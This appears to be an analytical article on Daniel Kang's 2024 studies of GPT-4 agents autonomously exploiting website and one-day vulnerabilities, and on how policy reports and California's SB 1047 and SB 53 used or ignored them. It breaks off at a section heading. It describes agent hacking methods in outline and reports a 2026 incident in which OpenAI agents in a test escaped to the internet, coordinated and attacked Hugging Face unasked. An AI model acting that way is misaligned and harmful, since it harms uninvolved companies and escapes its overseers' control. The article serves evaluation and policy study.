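# The influence of Daniel Kang's 2024 agent hacking results on AI policy and cyber evaluations

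## What the 2024 experiments showed and how Kang explained them

Daniel Kang is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In February, April and June 2024, his group published papers on whether large language models can break into computer systems without human help. All three papers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and reported that it could do so under certain conditions.

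Kang's 2024 results came out while AI companies and governments were still deciding how to test for hacking abilities. A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system carries out hacking tasks, and developers usually run one before they release a model. Some developers tie the results to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards. Governments have also set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, including the UK's AISI (called the AI Security Institute since February 2025) and the US CAISI.

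University research can affect AI policy and cyber evaluations to different degrees. A report may name Kang's papers as evidence (citation), or a company or institute may use their methods or test sets (adoption). Others may reach similar results with no documented link to Kang's group (parallel work), which is not evidence of influence, however closely the results agree.

### Agents, one-days and zero-days

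An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a browser or a terminal, and it chooses its own next steps toward a goal. This lets it carry out attacks, which a chatbot that only produces text cannot do. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, documents, memory and a way to plan. It runs each command the model writes and returns the result, and the model then picks the next command. Kang told IT Brew (2024), a trade publication, that this lets GPT-4 "basically run in a loop by asking itself to do things".

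The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly known software flaws, and each flaw's entry is called its CVE description. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is already public but still unpatched on the system under attack. A zero-day vulnerability is ordinarily a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. In Kang's tests, the term refers more loosely to a publicly known flaw whose CVE description the experimenters withheld from the agent.

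### The three experiments

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities in working websites that had databases but were isolated from real users. The agent had a browser, a terminal, six public documents on web hacking and a detailed prompt that urged it to try different strategies. Nobody told it which flaw a site had. It got five ten-minute attempts at each vulnerability, and the researchers counted a single success as enough because a real attacker needs to get in only once.

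By that measure GPT-4 succeeded on 11 of the 15, or 73.3%. Its individual attempts succeeded 42.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded on one flaw, and eight open-source models succeeded on none. When Fang and colleagues removed the documents and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%, so a good part of the result depended on those additions. They also tested the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

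In their April paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) moved to real software. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source programs, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue, and rebuilt each one in a sandbox. Eight were rated high or critical in severity. Eleven dated from after the end of GPT-4's training data, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Given the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts, and 40% of individual attempts worked. It exploited nine of the 11 newer flaws. Without the description, it exploited one of the 15 (7%).

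GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two widely used vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, all scored 0%. The scanners' score deserves little weight because Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the flaws, and they note that such scanners cannot exploit a flaw on their own.

Kang and his colleagues read the fall from 87% to 7% when the vulnerability description was removed as a sign that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in five of 15 cases and exploited only one of those five, which doesn't fit that reading well. Finding the flaw was therefore not the only difficulty, and the description apparently also supplied something the agent needed for the attack itself.

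In those tests, a lone agent without the description tended to pick one kind of attack and never switch to another. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) split the work among several agents. A planning agent explores the website, a manager decides which specialist to call, and six specialist agents attempt the attacks. All the flaws dated from after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the experimenters made sure the agents did not look them up with search engines. The prompts gave the agents some help, such as a user account on the target site.

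The figures for this experiment differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, the team of agents exploited 8 of 15 flaws within five attempts, which is the source of the New Atlas headline *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate*. A later version lists 14 flaws and gives success rates of 42% within five attempts and 18% on single attempts. In that version, the team did twice as well over five attempts as a lone agent without the description, and 4.3 times as well on single attempts. A lone agent with the description did about 1.8 times as well as the team. Two large open-source models in the same scaffold exploited none of the flaws. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published the work under the same title in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

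Kang's group also estimated what the attacks cost. The February estimate was $9.81 per website, against about $80 for a human analyst. The April estimate was $8.80 per exploit, against $25, and the later text of the June paper gives $24.40, against $75. These estimates are rough, as the group says. The human costs are a guess at the hours multiplied by $50, and the April comparison includes the cost of the agent's failed attempts but assumes that the human never fails.

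### What fifteen flaws can support

Thirteen out of 15 is 87%, but a test of that size leaves a lot of room around the number. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates with which a result is reasonably compatible, and the Wilson interval is a standard version for small counts. For a share *p* of successes in *n* trials, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

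where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 13/15 and n = 15, the centre comes out at 0.792 and the half-width at 0.171, so the interval runs from about 62% to 96%. The same sum for the other headline results gives the following.

| Test | Successes within five attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| February, sandboxed websites | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 48% to 89% |
| April, with the CVE description | 13 of 15 (87%) | 62% to 96% |
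| April, without the CVE description | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1% to 30% |
| June, team of agents, first version | 8 of 15 (53%) | 30% to 75% |
| June, team of agents, later text | 42% of 14 (nearest count: 6) | 21% to 67% |

These results don't establish whether the February agent or the April agent was better, because their intervals mostly overlap and the tasks differed. Even the open-source models' score of 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%. The test is still large enough to show that the April agent could exploit some real, known flaws, and that it did far better with the description (87%) than without it (7%). Both figures come from the same 15 flaws, and their intervals do not overlap.

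Fang and colleagues selected flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, whereas the interval assumes that the 15 flaws are a random draw from a larger population. They left out closed software and flaws with broken dependencies or vague CVE entries. Flaws that are easy to reproduce may well be easy to exploit too, and no formula corrects for that. The 87% is therefore not an estimate of the share of the world's known vulnerabilities that GPT-4 could exploit.

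### Rohlf's objection

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who had worked in penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), published an early objection on 19 February. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) complained that the February paper offered no comparison with existing tools such as sqlmap, which had long automated the same kinds of attacks. He also thought that finding one flaw across 50 websites, chosen for their age, was a poor result.

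In a post of 21 April, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) disputed the conclusions of the one-day paper. The agent had access to web search, so he looked for exploits it could have found there and located public ones for 11 of the flaws. All were simple, most were a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. He then gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw, and it failed because the description omits a detail that the public exploits contain. Fang and colleagues had suggested that their result might point to an "emergent capability" in GPT-4. Rohlf saw an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that joins existing pieces of code together, and no proof that the model can work out an exploit for itself. A day later, Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, shared the post with practitioners on the Dailydave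 security mailing list.

Rohlf's evidence is also limited, because he showed that the agent could have copied public exploits but not that it did, and he reports a single trial on a single flaw. Nobody outside the group could settle the point, since Fang and colleagues released neither the code nor the agent's outputs, and OpenAI had asked them not to make the prompts public. Without the CVE entry, the agent in the April paper exploited only one of the five flaws it correctly identified. That is roughly what one would expect if Rohlf is right, because an agent without the entry has a much harder time searching for the matching exploit.

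How much the objection matters depends on what one wants to know. It is hard to tell from this test whether GPT-4 can devise an attack from a written description, because a single web search would often have turned up the exploit. Someone worried about unskilled attackers may not care where the exploit came from. If the agent found it, adapted it to the target and ran it unaided on 13 systems, it still did work that an attacker would otherwise have to do, and attackers can search the web too. The June experiment, which barred agents from looking up the flaws, comes closer to the test Rohlf wanted, although Zhu and colleagues do not cite him. Its success rate was much lower.

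Later evidence has weakened Rohlf's broader judgment, made in April 2024, that there was little sign LLM agents could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had autonomously built eight working exploits across 18 recent Firefox security patches. Willison (2026) relayed Thomas Ptacek's forecast that agents would drastically change exploit development within months. These later developments cannot show whether GPT-4 worked out its exploits or looked them up, so they do not fix the flaw in the April 2024 paper's inference.

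### What Kang told journalists

The closest thing to an answer from Kang is a remark he made some days before Rohlf's April post, which did not mention Rohlf. He said in Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* that many people read the group as making strong claims about what agents can do today, whereas "what we're really trying to show is actually the trends and capabilities". This position is more modest than the papers suggest, since all three titles contain the word "can" without qualification. In February, Fang and colleagues had even called their results the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models, although they had reported a few pages earlier that the one flaw on a live website had done no concrete harm.

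Kang also told Axios that more advanced models released since January, when the group did most of its testing, might be able to do the same tasks. He said the work violated OpenAI's terms of service and could in principle get the team banned, though OpenAI had been responsive so far. He wanted such research to have a firmer legal basis.

Among the press coverage, the framing in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) differs most from Kang's own words. The article opens by claiming that such agents "can exploit most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems today", a generalisation from 13 hand-picked flaws. Kang is much more cautious further down, saying that the agent "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". He expected cyber threats to increase and advised organisations to apply security best practices, and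 he admitted he was unsure whether the case studies would help anyone stop an attack.

In his university's profile of him, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), Kang also proposed two tiers of access, with a limited model for the public that could not do the problematic tasks and a less restricted one for authorised developers. He put the media attention, which included New Scientist and The Register, partly down to luck, after people with large Twitter followings had shared the work. OpenAI's spokesperson thanked the researchers in a comment to The Register and said the company was always working to make its systems more robust against such abuse. Kang also told Adams that he had already spoken to policymakers and congressional staffers, and that NIST, the US standards institute, was thinking about the issue. He hoped his work would inform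 their decisions, but the profile does not show what the officials did with it.

By June, Kang was emphasizing the difference between a model and an agent. New Atlas reported his comment that GPT-4 in chatbot mode is "insufficient for understanding LLM capabilities" because it cannot hack anything in that mode. In a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he argued for teams of agents because single agents, though powerful, are limited by what current models can do.

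### How the findings blurred in retelling

On 1 July 2024, Waters (2024) reported in the Campus Technology article *UIUC Study* that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of one-day vulnerabilities, and gave the source as a new paper named "LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites". That is the title of the February paper, but the 87% figure comes from the April paper. Waters reported the April figures correctly, including the 7% success rate without descriptions. The February experiment was different: the agent attacked purpose-built websites without a description of the flaw and had a 73.3% success rate. Readers who confuse the two papers could wrongly conclude that an experiment found an agent could hack 87% of websites without being told their flaws.

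Other errors were smaller. New Atlas called the team of agents "550% more efficient" than a single agent, but its own counts of 8 flaws for the team and 3 for the single agent make the team 2.7 times as successful. Adams, writing for Kang's own department, called the GPT-4 tool "open source", but GPT-4 was not one of the open-source models in the February test, all of which scored zero.

Confusing one-day with zero-day vulnerabilities changes the finding most. This error appears in *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), a machine-written entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry's summary correctly states that GPT-4 worked from public advisories and had an 87% success rate, but the explanation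 below it calls the same flaws zero-day vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws with the advisories and only one in the zero-day condition, without them.

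## Citations in government and AI safety institute reports

At least two official documents from 2024 cite papers by Kang's group. In May, an international team of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited the February paper in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. In July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a policy agency in the US Department of Commerce, cited the February and April papers in footnotes to the *Public Safety* chapter of *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

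| Document | Paper cited | Claim the citation supports | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | February (websites) | AI systems can carry out narrow cyber tasks, such as hacking a very insecure website | The task is narrow and the site "highly insecure" |
| Bengio, May 2024 | February (websites) | Models apparently cannot carry out multi-step cyber tasks that need longer planning | None about the experiment |
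| NTIA, July 2024 | April (one-day flaws) | Fine-tuning models on cyber tasks could help attackers | None |
| NTIA, July 2024 | February (websites) | Attackers could automate the finding and exploiting of flaws | The evidence is "initial" and concerns closed models |

None of the four citations gives the number of flaws tested or mentions the sandbox. NTIA also leaves out that the agent in the April paper was given the CVE description, on which its success depended.

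### The interim International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The UK's AI safety institute hosted the secretariat, but the experts had full discretion over the content, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government. The citation therefore shows that the expert writers thought the February paper worth using, but it is not an endorsement by the institute.

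Bengio et al. cite the February paper on both sides of the question in their section on cyber offence. It is one of four sources for the claim that AI systems can already do things like hack a highly insecure website. The other three cover the penetration-testing tool PentestGPT, the attack automation system AutoAttacker, and attempts to gain higher privileges on Linux machines. These three would support the general claim without the paper from Kang's group, although the website example fits that paper best.

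In the next sentence, the interim report cites the same paper as evidence that models cannot do multi-step tasks that require longer planning, alongside Google DeepMind's tests of dangerous capabilities and a study of how language models handle hacking challenges. This second use is odd because Fang and colleagues had presented their result as evidence of fairly complex attacks, and the interim report doesn't identify the part of the experiment that points the other way. The citation may refer to the four flaws out of 15 that GPT-4 failed to exploit, but four failures on small test websites are weak evidence about long-range planning.

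"Highly insecure" is a fair qualifier and a more careful description than the paper's own title. The accompanying diagram, which the report's writers took from the February paper, is less careful. In their caption, a novice hacker gives the model security information and textbooks, points it at a website and gets back a working attack. No novice took part in the experiment. The researchers chose the documents and wrote the detailed prompt, and the result depended on that work, which the caption attributes to a novice.

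The report found no substantial evidence yet that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that would tip the balance towards attackers. The April paper, published a month before the report, is not among the references for the cyber section. Elsewhere, the report lists the ability to find and exploit software flaws among the capabilities that could disproportionately raise the risk of losing control of AI systems. It cites DeepMind's tests for that claim, not the February paper.

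Full editions followed in January 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*) and February 2026 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The interim report's citation of the February 2024 paper doesn't show whether either full edition kept it or replaced it with newer work. The 2026 report's references include evaluators' own results, such as the UK institute's May 2024 evaluation update and a 2025 report on the DeepSeek-V3 model by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems.

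The UK institute has one other reported link to the papers. According to a news aggregator, Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, shared the one-day paper in April 2024 and called for investment in cyber defence. This second-hand account deserves little weight without the original post. Even if accurate, it records one official's reaction, not a finding or policy of the institute.

### NTIA's report on open model weights

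A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. NTIA was considering whether the US government should restrict such releases, so it needed to know the marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what attackers can already do with closed models and existing tools.

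Kang's papers contain evidence on how much open models help attackers, but NTIA does not use it. GPT-4 is a closed model, and every open-source model in the February and April tests scored zero. Taken at face value, those scores suggest that the open models of early 2024 did little to help attackers run this kind of agent. The tests were small and open models have improved since, so the scores could not have settled the policy question, but they were the most relevant results in either paper for a report on open weights.

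NTIA cites the April paper in a footnote to its claim that fine-tuning a model on cyber tasks (training an existing model further on selected material) could help attackers, especially those who operate often enough to have good training data. The claim may well be true, but the April paper is not evidence for it because Fang and colleagues did not fine-tune any models in that work.

In the second footnote, NTIA quotes the February paper at some length and attributes the ability only to "some closed-weight foundation models". The quotation includes the claim that GPT-4 can find "vulnerabilities in websites in the wild". The plural comes from the paper, but the claim is based on a single flaw on a single live site, which the footnote doesn't mention.

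An assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directly follows the quotation. The NCSC expected that finding and exploiting flaws would still depend on human expertise in the near term, and that any limited benefit would very probably go to attackers who were already capable. It also saw a realistic possibility that shortages of skill, time and money would matter less as better models spread. The NCSC published this assessment on 24 January 2024, before either paper, so it could not have taken them into account, although its placement after the quotation makes it look like an official response.

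The footnote ends with the possible consequences of a successful attack on electrical grids, financial infrastructure or government agencies. NTIA states this as a conditional, but the scenario differs greatly from the experiments. Neither experiment involved a power grid or anything like one, and Rohlf pointed out that most of the April flaws were familiar types of weakness in web frameworks.

NTIA is more restrained in the main text than in this footnote. It calls the marginal cyber risk of open weights unclear and expects it to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so AI models might merely continue the trend. NTIA thinks that in the near term, AI might help attackers most with phishing and other forms of deception, which Kang's group did not test.

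NTIA then weighed three approaches: restricting open weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised against restricting the wide availability of weights, although some readers of the papers cited in its footnotes might have wanted restrictions. The text those footnotes support would read much the same without the papers, and the footnotes do not show whether the papers influenced NTIA's judgement.

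### From a sandbox to the risk of attack

Both documents use laboratory results as evidence about real-world danger. The fact that an agent exploited these flaws in a sandbox is a reason to believe that AI raises the risk of cyberattack only if the agent also works on real targets, at a price attackers will pay. It must also let people do things they could not already do, or do far more of them, and the attacks must come before defenders have fixed the flaws.

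Kang's group claimed slightly more about real targets than it had tested. In the April paper's ethics statement, Fang and colleagues wrote that agents "can be used to hack real-world systems", although they ran every attack in a sandbox. The claim is reasonable for the flawed program itself, because a sandboxed copy runs the same code as a live one. But a live system may also have a firewall, monitoring software and staff who notice five failed attempts in a row, and the experiments did not measure how much these defenses would have helped. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that concentrating on open-source web software may have biased their sample of flaws.

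The low April estimate of $8.80 per exploit assumes that the attacker already knows which system has the flaw. An attacker who has to search for victims also pays for the failed attempts, so the cost of a break-in is roughly the cost of trying one target divided by the share of targets that are vulnerable. At the February estimate of $9.81 per website, and with one vulnerable site found in about 50 live sites, that comes to around $490. A human tester at $80 per site would need $4,000 for the same search, so the agent is still cheaper, but this comparison doesn't show whether the attack would be profitable.

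A later project by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes shows the same difference in dollar terms. They tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds. Anthropic reports that three models developed exploits worth $4.6 million in total on contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. The researchers then ran two of the models, in simulation, on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 altogether, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. This result, which comes from smart contracts rather than websites, supports the cost premise only narrowly, since it suggests that an autonomous search for unknown flaws could just about pay for itself.

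The premise about skill has the least support in the 2024 papers, even though the interim report's diagram relies on it in depicting a novice attacker. Testing it would require giving the agent to some unskilled people, withholding it from others and comparing how far each group got, but the studies by Kang's group had no human participants. In 2024 a beginner would also have had to build the scaffold, since the group had not released its own. That barrier is weakened by the fact that one competent person can build an agent and share it with thousands of others. Skilled attackers can already exploit such flaws, so their likely gain is the ability to attack more systems at once. Nothing in the papers contradicts the NCSC's view that capable attackers would benefit first.

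The last premise concerns patching. Bengio and the other writers note that patching takes labour and time, which gives attackers time to attack. An agent that turns a new CVE description into a working attack within minutes would let them start on the first day. The April experiment did not test this. Rohlf found public exploits for most of the flaws it used, so attackers didn't need GPT-4 to get in before the patch. The experiment would have been better evidence about patching if the researchers had used flaws disclosed that week and timed the agent.

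Defenders can use the same technology to shorten the delay. The interim report said AI could greatly reduce the time people spend finding and fixing flaws, though it also saw limits to AI's defensive use. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes, explicitly as speculation, organisations that use AI agents to find flaws in the software they run and patch them without waiting for the vendor. Such patches might be wrong or break other software, and it is unclear who would be liable. If owners hesitate to install them, the flaws stay open even when agents write the patches quickly.

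Agents raise the overall risk only if they help attackers more than defenders. Zhu and colleagues said in June 2024 that it was unclear which side would benefit more, and the two official documents are no more definite.

There is now much better evidence that AI can find unknown flaws than the 2024 papers provided. In 2026, a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, relayed reports that a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. This still does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, because Firefox's developers can repair the same flaws that others could exploit if they got to them first. The severity of the 271 flaws was not disclosed, so the count does not show how many of them an attacker could have used.

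## Autonomous hacking and California's SB 1047

While Kang's group was publishing its results, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which listed cyberattacks among the dangers of advanced AI. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The link between the papers and the bill is weak at best, since the two main committee analyses and the sponsors' FAQ never mention the papers.

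### The cyber provisions

SB 1047 placed duties on companies that develop very large models, not on people who might use them to hack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes the bill at that stage. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before release, the developer had to write a safety protocol, test for the risk of "critical harm" and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm.

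Under SB 1047, critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether in one incident or several related ones. A separate clause applied the same threshold to a model that autonomously did something that would be a serious or violent felony for a human. Legislators narrowed the cyber clause in August. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the near-final text, under which the clause applied only if the model conducted the attack itself or provided "precise instructions" for it.

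The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, thought the $500 million damage threshold was far too high and very hard to assess in early testing. It wanted developers to assess any system that could help attack critical infrastructure, whatever the likely damage. Kang's test on 15 flaws illustrates the difficulty, because it measured how many flaws an agent could exploit and not the damage in dollars. Developers would have had to use their judgement to estimate the damage from such results.

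### What the two sides cited

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, does not mention Kang or his work, although the February paper was already public. The Assembly analysis and the sponsors' FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, do not mention him either, although the April paper was also public by the time of the Assembly analysis. Web searches for the papers and the bill together found no citation from either side, but one may exist in the letters, op-eds and floor speeches from the debate.

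The bill's supporters cited other evidence. Wiener told the Senate committee that safety testing by AI developers and independent auditors had found "warning signs" in current models, though not yet hazardous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety pointed to demonstrations from the previous week, in which agents wrote code and took hundreds of actions without human oversight. These demonstrations were too recent to include the February paper. The center also quoted METR's warning that developers now needed to check carefully whether systems more capable than GPT-4 could replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm.

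The February paper would have been relevant to one exchange in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill made developers write "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". The committee replied with a public statement on extinction risk that industry leaders had signed, and with endorsements of the bill from Bengio and another leading AI researcher, Geoffrey Hinton. On the narrow question of hacking, an experiment in which GPT-4 broke into test websites would have been a more direct answer than the signatures, though it would not have shown that a catastrophe was likely.

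Bengio comes closest to being an indirect link, since he backed the bill and chaired the interim international report that cites the February paper. But the Senate analysis quoted his endorsement in early April, before the report came out in May. The quoted endorsement refers to AI systems "beyond a certain level of capability" and does not mention hacking.

Cyberattacks were prominent in the public case for the bill. When the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, listed attacks on critical infrastructure first among the dangers. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) also gave cyberattacks as the first example of the misuse that the bill aimed to curb. These sources show that people in Sacramento were worried about AI hacking, but they don't show what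 prompted the worry.

### How the results could have helped supporters

The bill's definition of "post-training modification" is the part that best matches Kang's experiments. It covered changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving it tools or data or combining it with other software. Fang and colleagues built their agents this way. Under the bill, a developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of such changes.

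The February experiment is a good argument for that requirement, because GPT-4 did far worse without the documents and the detailed prompt. A developer that tested the model only without them would have badly underestimated what a competent outsider could get it to do.

An earlier version of the bill came even closer to describing Kang's group. It counted capabilities that appeared only after modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". But that provision was in the bill by 20 March, so the April paper cannot have inspired it, and there is no evidence that the February paper did.

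The August text also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause them. A developer might have used this exclusion to attribute such harms to the scaffold. Kang's comparisons would have made that defence difficult, because weaker models almost always failed at the same tasks.

The other exclusion covered harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Rohlf's point that most of the April flaws had public exploits could have been legally relevant here. No court had to interpret the exclusion because the bill was vetoed, but it would probably have applied if a model only gave a user such an exploit. The case for applying it seems much weaker if the model runs the attack itself, because the harm then comes from the model's actions as well as the information it provided.

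The March version of the bill gave developers a broader exemption. It counted a harm only if causing it would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model, and Kang had said that his agent could do nothing an expert human couldn't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that, under this wording, the law might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee limited the exemption to publicly accessible information, so a developer could no longer escape the bill by arguing that a skilled human could have carried out the same hack.

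### How they could have helped opponents

SB 1047 would have placed no duties on OpenAI for GPT-4, the model in Kang's experiments, regardless of how well it could hack websites, because it was trained with too little computation. The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations, and Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the threshold was in the wrong place because smaller models can present much greater risks than larger ones. Kang's results give this some support, since a model well below the threshold exploited real software flaws. But the weaker models' failures fit Wiener's claim that performance tends to rise with the computing power used in training, and one model's success is not enough to determine where the threshold should be.

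The Assembly committee asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely". It thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to, and that the definition would then need updating. Its amendments allowed a state body to adjust the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum, so California would have needed a new law to cover a cheaper model capable of dangerous hacking. Mowshowitz concluded that regulators could exempt more models but could not meaningfully extend the bill to cheaper ones.

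Exploiting a known flaw is also a long way from causing $500 million of damage. If each break-in cost the victim $50,000, an attacker would need 10,000 related break-ins to reach the bill's threshold. These would cost the attacker only about $88,000 at the April paper's estimate of $8.80 per exploit. The main obstacle would be finding 10,000 vulnerable systems that count as critical infrastructure and breaking into them before their owners reacted.

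The sponsors wrote in their FAQ that the harms in the bill require "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess", though models might acquire them within a couple of years. They were also reassuring critics that the bill applied only to models larger than any in existence. If they had cited GPT-4's hacking, critics could have asked why the bill did not cover that model. This could be why the sponsors had little use for Kang's papers, although that is a guess about their motives.

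### The veto and SB 53

Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

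Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and in 2025 he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to be more open about safety and to report some incidents, but it drops SB 1047's shutdown and outside-audit requirements. The bill still covers autonomous hacking. The catastrophic risks it addresses include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

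### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate with each other, and about 700 joined the attack.

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

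| | SB 1047, August 2024 text (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incidents during a developer's own tests | No exclusion in the definition | Reportable incidents occur outside an evaluation |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
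| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |

The wording of SB 1047 makes Wiener's claim plausible. The bill defined a safety incident partly as a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and partly as a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit both. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so the $500 million threshold still matters. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one technology company fell far below that threshold. The attorney general could have answered that hundreds of agents attacking together without permission made a far worse attack more likely. The bill does not settle which argument is right.

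Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack is less clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks mandatory audits and additional safety duties could have helped developers prevent such losses of control. A yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed within weeks, but it would at least have given outsiders a right to examine OpenAI's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that investigated the attack, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess whether the safeguards had worked.

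After the incident, Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still wants federal regulation. Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53. Wiener, who is now campaigning for Congress on AI safety, says he was right and the critics were wrong. He has a good case about autonomous hacking, which is no longer hypothetical, but the attack did not cause the mass deaths or crippled infrastructure that his bill was meant to prevent.

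None of these people credited Kang's papers when they explained their views to Mission Local. In September 2026, Wiener and two lawmakers from other states called for slower AI development. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, from Wiener's office, attributed the timing to new reports on the Hugging Face attack, which the lawmakers called a "warning shot", and to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

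The incident also raised a problem that Kang's group had not studied, because OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. In the 2024 experiments, researchers told the agents to hack and chose the targets, so the results were mainly a warning about what a malicious user could do.

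## Use in AI developers' and institutes' hacking tests

Kang's 2024 experiments demonstrated that GPT-4 could carry out certain attacks, but a developer needs a repeatable test to find out whether its next model is more dangerous. Such a test needs a fixed set of tasks and an automatic way to check whether each attack worked. Evaluators also have to report the scaffold and the number of attempts, because both affect the score. To base a decision on the score, the developer needs a capability threshold to compare it with.

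Fang and colleagues did not release the code or prompts for their 2024 papers, so a developer could cite the 87% result but could not run the same test on a newer model. In March 2025, Kang's group published CVE-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks and code anyone can download. OpenAI and CAISI later used it.

### The citation in OpenAI's system card

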